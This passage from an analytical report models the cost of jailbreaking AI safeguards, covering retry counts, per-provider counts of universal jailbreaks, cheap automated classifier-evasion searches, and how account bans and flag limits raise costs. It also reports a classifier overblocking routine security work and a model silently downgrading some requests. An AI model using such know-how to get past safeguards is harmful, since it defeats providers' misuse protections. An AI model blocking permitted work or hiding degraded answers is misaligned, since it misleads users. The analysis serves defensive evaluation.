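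The results also depend on who is searching. No participant in the bounty program found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got every question answered as fully as an unguarded model would answer it. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In December 2025, Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, but that every system tested had eventually failed.

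Other contests report successes per attempt, a rate that combines attempts to find a working attack with attempts that reuse one. In a November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 people got any breaks, averaging 133 each. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who sent a few hundred would have succeeded. Some people may have sent only a handful, but the pattern would also be expected if a minority found an attack that worked and kept using it.

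### Differences between providers

K varies greatly between companies. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four providers' leading models with 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from a library of known techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer built from the same library. They counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one of five domains.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-made | Average cost of finding one at random |
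|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The highest K among the models is more than 200 times the lowest. An attacker with a choice of models can pick the one with the lowest K, so a strong safeguard on one model protects against a given misuse only to the extent that the other models are less capable or equally well guarded.

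The table also shows that an expert's choices produced a higher share of universal jailbreaks than random assembly did, at 77% compared with 6% against Grok 4.5 and 46% compared with 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert hadn't tuned those choices to any particular model. The 63 successes aren't 63 separate weaknesses, because many of the jailbreaks share components. In a second, more detailed cost estimate, Timm and colleagues discount near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea may all fail after a single fix.

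That second estimate shows how much money an attacker saves by learning from early failures. A blind attacker tests every candidate in 103 trials, enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably. A more careful attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. For the median domain, this cuts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by more than 80% on both models, from $925 to $164 on Grok 4.5 and from about $3,300 to $393 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

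These prices cover only the queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Gray Swan has since tested newer models and puts the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. These breaks need not be universal, so a model can have a nonzero rate in these tests and still have no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard.

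If a universal jailbreak exists in the pool, finding it by random search would probably cost at least $14,200, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for clean trials. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them at scale was too expensive, so the figure isn't a minimum for attackers who use them. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated search that learned only whether each query was blocked and still got past two leading companies' classifiers for a few hundred dollars each. However, the search drew so many flags that the companies would probably have banned an ordinary account.

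## From attempts to cost: bans, retry limits and prices

An attempt count becomes a cost once attempts and accounts have prices:

expected cost = expected attempts × price per attempt + expected accounts × cost per account

At one cent per attempt, the 5,000 attempts in the earlier example cost $50, and the 95% budget of about 15,000 attempts costs $150. The prompt that raises the harmful rate to 0.9 needs 111 attempts on average, which cost $1.11. Real attempts can cost less. UK AISI's automated search sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's system for roughly $330, or about 0.05 cents each. Typing 5,000 prompts by hand would take about 44 hours at the average pace of Anthropic's bounty participants, but a script can send them automatically.

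At these prices, the cost of attempts will deter hardly any attackers. A provider has more control over the second term, which covers how many accounts an attacker uses up and what each one costs.

### Falling prices

Attempts also get cheaper over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. 5,000 attempts would cost $1,500 at the first price and $2 at the second.

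If the one-cent price of an attempt fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the $50 cost would drop to $3.85 after one year and 30 cents after two. To keep the cost at $50, a designer would have to raise the expected number of attempts to 65,000 after one year and 845,000 after two.

But the 13-fold figure tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, not the cost of attacking one particular model. Next year the cheapest may be another company's model, with a different filter and a different S. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Someone who needs an ability that only the newest model has must pay that model's price. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, hard sciences and games, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The figure also leaves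 out the cost of accounts and people's time.

Other measures of price fall much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of the same models month to month and found that they fell only about 10% a year, which would reduce the $50 to about $45. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two mathematics benchmarks in which prices fall between 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold per year. Because these estimates differ so much, an evaluator should report the number of attempts and the dated price separately, so that readers can update the price.

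### Closing an account after several flags

Suppose a provider closes an account after b flags, and the filter flags only harmful answers. Harmless answers then bring the attacker no closer to success or to a ban, so we can ignore them. Each harmful answer passes with probability m and draws a flag with probability 1 − m. The account fails only if the filter blocks each of the first b harmful answers, so

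chance of success per account = 1 − (1 − m)ᵇ

With m = 0.01 and b = 5, each account has a 4.9% chance of success, and an attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. With b = 1, the average is 100 accounts.

The number of accounts the attacker uses does not depend on the harmful rate h, because a model that refuses more often only spaces the harmful answers further apart. An account lasts about 245 attempts at h = 0.02 and about five at h = 0.9, but the attacker uses up 20 accounts in both cases. The total number of attempts is still 1/S.

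A prompt that gets past the model's refusals therefore reduces the number of attempts needed but not the number of accounts. If an account costs $10, the original prompt costs $50 for attempts and $204 for accounts, or $254 in all. The prompt with h = 0.9 costs $205, a saving of less than a fifth.

Bans work best against projects that need many harmful answers. An account yields an average of bm/(1 − m) harmful answers before it is banned. In the example, this average is 0.05, so 100 answers would take nearly 2,000 accounts.

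A filter that misses most harmful answers can still help if the ban comes quickly. Suppose an attacker has a good jailbreak and the filter catches only 5% of the harmful answers. If the first flag closes the account, the chance of getting 100 answers is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the fifth flag closes it, the chance is about 40%. Both figures assume that the filter catches each answer independently. A jailbreak that the filter never recognizes would draw no flags.

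### What changes the number of accounts

Twenty accounts is an average. The median is 14, and the 95% budget is about 60.

False alarms make the number of accounts depend on h again. If the filter also flags 0.1% of harmless answers, an attacker with the original prompt needs about 21 accounts instead of 20. If h were only 0.0001, the attacker would need about 220, because most of the flags would come from harmless answers.

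Differences in m between requests have little effect on the chance of success with one account, but a large effect with many. Suppose m is 0.02 for half of the requests and zero for the rest, which keeps the average at 0.01. The chance of success with one account is 4.8%, almost the same as if m were 0.01 for every request. With 60 accounts it is about 50% rather than 95%, because half of the requests never get a harmful answer through.

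A limit on flags is harder to apply when a company builds an app on a language model and sends all its users' requests through one account. At one flag per 2,000 harmless requests, an app with a million such requests a day would collect 500 flags a day and reach a limit of five in about a quarter of an hour. The provider could raise the limit for such accounts, but then one abusive user could hide among the honest ones. It would be better for the app to attach an identifier to each user so that the provider can count flags per user.

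Bans can also make searching for a reusable jailbreak much more expensive. UK AISI ran its search on accounts that were exempt from bans. If even a tenth of its 660,000 queries had drawn flags, a five-flag limit would have closed about 13,200 ordinary accounts. At $10 per account, the $330 search would have cost more than $130,000.

### Honest users who reach the limit

A strict limit also catches people who have done nothing wrong. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic, an honest user who makes 1,000 requests would be flagged 0.5 times on average. The table assumes that all flags on honest users are independent false alarms.

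| Flags before a ban | Accounts per harmful answer at m = 0.01 | Honest users banned within 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 39% |
| 2 | 50 | 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.017% |
| 10 | 10 | fewer than one in a billion |

At the newer refusal rate, a limit of five flags bans only about 1.7 in 10,000 honest users, which looks like a good compromise. At the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first system, a third of honest users would have reached five flags. Heavy use also leads to bans. Even at the newer rate, 56% of honest users would reach five flags within 10,000 requests, so a provider has to let old flags expire or count flags per thousand requests.

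Real false alarms aren't independent, because some people ask about sensitive subjects every day. Anthropic says it expects the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing and exploit development for now, although both are routine for security professionals. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as tests of cryptographic protocols for research, to leave a "safety margin". After tightening a classifier in June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

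Suppose 1% of users work in such fields and receive half of all flags. Their flag rate is then 2.5%, so each gets about 25 flags in 1,000 requests, and nearly all of them reach the limit of five. About 1% of all honest users lose their accounts, almost 60 times the share in the table, even though the overall flag rate is the same.

In a population of a million users with 100 attackers, the five-flag rule would close the accounts of about 95 attackers and 10,000 honest users. If a provider applied the rule automatically, about 99% of those closures would be mistakes. The provider needs a person, or at least a better classifier, to review the flagged exchanges before it closes an account.

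The provider could also block at one threshold and count flags toward a ban only at a higher one. If only half of the harmful answers produced a counted flag, the attacker would need about 11 accounts instead of 20, but far fewer security researchers might reach the limit.

Appeals can correct some mistaken bans. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans) and overturned 42,000 bans (about 11% of appeals). These numbers cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they don't give a false-ban rate for output filters. Some honest users never appeal, and people with disposable accounts have little reason to.

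Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get and help a provider recognize people it has already banned. They can also shut out people who have broken no content rule. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026), users complained that they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents.

### Comparing the levers

The table uses the cost formula to roughly compare these measures. Its baseline is h = 0.02, m = 0.01, one cent per attempt, an assumed $10 per account and a ban after five flags. It leaves out false alarms.

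| Change | Cost of attempts | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 20 | $254 |
| No bans | $50 | 1 | $60 |
| Miss rate halved | $100 | 40 | $504 |
| Ban after the first flag | $50 | 100 | $1,050 |
| Account price raised to $100 | $50 | 20 | $2,090 |
| Attempts 13 times cheaper | $3.85 | 20 | $208 |
| Ban takes effect 20 harmful answers late | $50 | 4.5 | $95 |

A lower miss rate is the only change here that raises both terms, and it also protects against someone who has just one account. If it comes from a stricter threshold, though, honest users get more false alarms. More expensive accounts have the largest effect in the table, but that depends on the assumed prices. An attacker who can get cheap stolen accounts would spend much less.

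Rate limits make an attack slower rather than more expensive. At 100 attempts a day, 5,000 attempts take 50 days on one account, but two and a half days on 20 accounts in parallel. Rate limits do little against a prompt with a high harmful rate, since 111 attempts take just over a day. Limiting how often someone can resend the same blocked prompt stops plain retrying, but an attacker can reword the prompt, so the limit has to cover close variants too. If the provider regenerates blocked answers itself, it also needs to cap the number of regenerations.

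The provider can also hide the filter's verdict, for example by quietly passing the request to a weaker model. This doesn't change S for a fixed prompt, but it makes the search for a better prompt harder because the attacker can't easily tell a block from a poor answer. Honest users can't tell either. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers objected and that the company apologized and made the downgrades visible within days. Hidden verdicts would probably be easier to defend for weapons questions, but a degraded answer could still harm a biologist who didn't know it was degraded.

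With a delayed ban, the attacker also can't tell which prompt caused it. But if an account stays open for another 20 harmful answers after the fifth flag, the attacker's chance of success rises from 4.9% to 22% (last row of the table). Holding back the answers during the review would avoid this, but honest users would have to wait too.

Monitoring across many requests, which UK AISI recommends, can defeat attackers who open new accounts. If the provider recognizes that 20 accounts belong to one person and pools their flags, the attacker has a 4.9% chance in total instead of 4.9% per account. The provider can also link accounts wrongly, for instance when colleagues share a network or a payment card, so it should review the links before closing the whole group.

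### What Anthropic has disclosed about enforcement

Some inputs to the cost model are public. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, the new classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, which would put m below 0.01 for that technique. The figure alone doesn't show whether retrying a blocked prompt would help.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are also drafting a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a lower score for "ease of weaponization" if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. The lower score makes sense when a person has to retry by hand, but a script can make 5,000 attempts for $50. The number of retries is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the evaluator also reports how many flags those retries trigger.

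Totals for bans are harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and about eight times as many in the following six months. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is consistent with stronger safeguards on those models, but the company chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse.

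Enforcement also costs the provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A provider therefore has a financial reason to set b high. Outsiders could more easily judge a ban policy if companies published b and the share of bans that come from filter flags.

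### A reporting template

An evaluator can put the main results in a short table. The one below uses the spread from the earlier Beta example and invented results for 150 requests with 100 attempts each.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model, filter version, temperature and test date |
| Sample | 150 requests, one wording each, 100 answers per wording |
| Success within N attempts | 9% at 1, 41% at 10, 74% at 100 |
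| Spread between requests | Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 |
| 95% budget | About 6,600 attempts per request, extrapolated |
| Flags per success | 8 overall, with the median request listed separately |
| Judge | Name and version, share of harmful answers caught, share of harmless answers wrongly marked |
| Prices | Cost per attempt and per account, with the date |
| Ban rule | Flags before closure, how long flags last, average delay |

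The 95% budget here is the number of attempts after which 95% of the requests have received at least one harmful answer. This budget is extrapolated, so the forecast from Biroli's law should appear next to it.

The overall number of flags per success can mislead, because easy requests supply most of the successes. A request with an S of 0.001 could draw hundreds of flags for each harmful answer while the overall figure stays at eight. The ban formula requires the miss rate for the specific request, so the evaluator should publish flags and successes for each request and state how many of the reported successes a person checked.
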